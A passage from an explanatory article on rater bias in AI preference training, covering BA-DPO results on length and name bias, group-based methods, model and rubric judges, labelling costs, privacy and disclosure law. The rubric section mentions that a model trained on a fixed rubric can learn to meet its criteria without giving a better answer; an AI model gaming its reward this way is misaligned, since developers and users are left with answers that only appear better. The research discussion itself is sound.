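| 0.5 billion parameters, Black names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 94.1% |
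| 8 billion parameters, women's names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 94.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, Black names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 90.4% |

Plain DPO amplified a moderate bias into a behaviour the model showed almost every time. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift, with no loss in quality as measured by a separate reward model. However, the test favours BA-DPO because the simulated raters followed the same formula that the method assumes. A signature is also much easier to separate from answer quality than tone or political slant would be.

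The researchers then used 30,847 labels from MultiPref's real raters and treated length as the bias. BA-DPO added about half as much length as DPO. The smaller model's average answer grew from 289 tokens to 385 with DPO and to between 335 and 341 with BA-DPO. The larger model's average grew from 310 tokens to 378 with DPO and to between 344 and 347 with BA-DPO.

Removing all of a model's preference for longer answers might not be desirable, since a longer answer is sometimes better. To check for remaining bias, Ferrara and colleagues compared how well each model predicted raters' choices in pairs with a clear difference in length and in other pairs. A model that relies on length does better when the lengths clearly differ. For the smaller model, this advantage was 12.6 percentage points with DPO and at most 1.9 with BA-DPO. R-DPO, an earlier correction designed for length, cut more tokens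 but reversed the advantage, which suggests it taught the model to prefer short answers.

Results for formatting were less clear. DPO barely changed how often either model used Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text, so there was little to correct. But the smaller model relied on formatting when it predicted raters' choices, and BA-DPO almost eliminated this reliance.

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that a developer names. When the researchers named one of the two planted biases, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in the model. An audit that finds unexpected preferences could supply the list of attributes.

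### Modelling groups and individuals

Methods that model groups of raters separately did little to reduce the planted biases. Group-DRO removed only 4 to 18% of the shift, because it addresses disagreement between groups and most raters shared the bias. EM-DPO sorts raters into types by their labels and trains a separate language model for each type. It put at least 54 of the 60 raters into one type and left the preference for women's names almost as strong as under DPO. It also took five times as many training steps. Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods, so the original developers might get better results.

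These methods are better suited to differences a developer wants to keep. If some users want religious advice and others want secular advice, a separate reward model for each group could serve both. Jury learning, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention as an alternative to a single majority label, keeps the views of individual raters who dissent. Siththaranjan and colleagues have a reward model predict a range of scores for each response, and a wide range can indicate hidden disagreement.

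BA-DPO treats differences between raters as labelling errors, while a group model treats them as differences in what raters want. The labels can't show which description is right. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can reveal how biased raters are relative to one another but not the bias they all share. If every rater favours long answers equally, the data look the same whether length makes an answer better or the raters share a prejudice.

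By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the base policy, which may itself be biased. A developer can set a different target, such as equal use of men's and women's names, but has to justify that choice on other grounds.

### Replacing people with models, principles or rubrics

A model that labels the pairs doesn't get tired, rush to meet a quota or bring stress from another job. Using one model also removes differences in raters' backgrounds and in how they interpret the guidelines. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

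People can debate the principles, but the labels still depend on which model interprets them. Very general principles leave more to the model's judgement. *C3AI* describes an experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made an assistant relatively harmless, but specific principles gave finer control.

The judging model can also retain a human bias. If stressed raters had taught GPT-4o to comfort users too readily, GPT-4o's labels could pass that style on to Tulu 3 without Tulu 3 ever learning from those raters directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias could spread from model to model this way with no person involved.

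Rubrics break a judgement into smaller parts. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work has found consistent gains from training on rubrics. They warn that if a rubric stays the same throughout training, a model can learn to meet its criteria without giving a better answer. Their method adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses.

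Whoever writes or selects the criteria can still introduce bias. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics from criteria that participants in OpenAI's public-input exercise wrote or rated. The full version covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. The core version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some participants wanted the model to object morally, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The core rubric includes neither criterion, so a model trained on it would get no guidance on the question that divided participants. The rubric does require the model to challenge the stereotype, warn about legal penalties, mention the business case for women leaders and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed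 at men. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

To test the rubrics, the team asked 982 people to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of comparisons in individual rankings and about 75% in the group's combined ranking. The rubrics therefore predict a crowd's preferences better than an individual's, as averaged ratings usually do.

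Rubrics can also help developers inspect a reward model they already have. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model's behaviour into readable criteria. Before tuning a language model, a developer could check these criteria for tendencies such as rewarding flattery.

### Costs, privacy and disclosure

Repeated labels are affordable when each rater produces many labels. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, 100 repeated items would add at least $100 to the cost of a rater who produces 1,000 labels, or about 10%. They are impractical for a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, whose 6,400 raters each contributed about 20 to 30 labels to the finished dataset. Repeating 100 items per rater would have required 640,000 extra labels. Such a project could instead repeat a few items per rater and estimate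 consistency for the whole pool.

Records that link labels to individual raters create privacy risks. An estimate of a rater's bias towards names associated with one race could damage their reputation or lose them work. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating identifiers and bias estimates as personal data. Their results suggest that developers can often do without them, because the version of BA-DPO with one shared bias term needs no identifiers and removed about as much bias as the version with individual terms. An audit for strain would be more intrusive, since it might require records of raters' hours, breaks and exposure to distressing material.

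Someone also has to decide which preferences count as bias. Ferrara and colleagues say the people affected should help make this decision. In practice, developers make it, and they can overrule the public, as OpenAI did on tailored political content.

Current disclosure rules give outsiders limited help. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers both pretraining and post-training. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators on where their data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for bias. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the types of labels and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

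Neither law specifically requires developers to publish rater guidelines, raters' backgrounds or individual labels. A developer can therefore list preference data in a public summary without describing who judged the responses or what instructions they had. US lawmakers could also face a constitutional challenge if they tried to control the instructions themselves. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Requiring companies to publish their existing guidelines would still let them decide the contents, but US courts also limit what the government can force companies to disclose.
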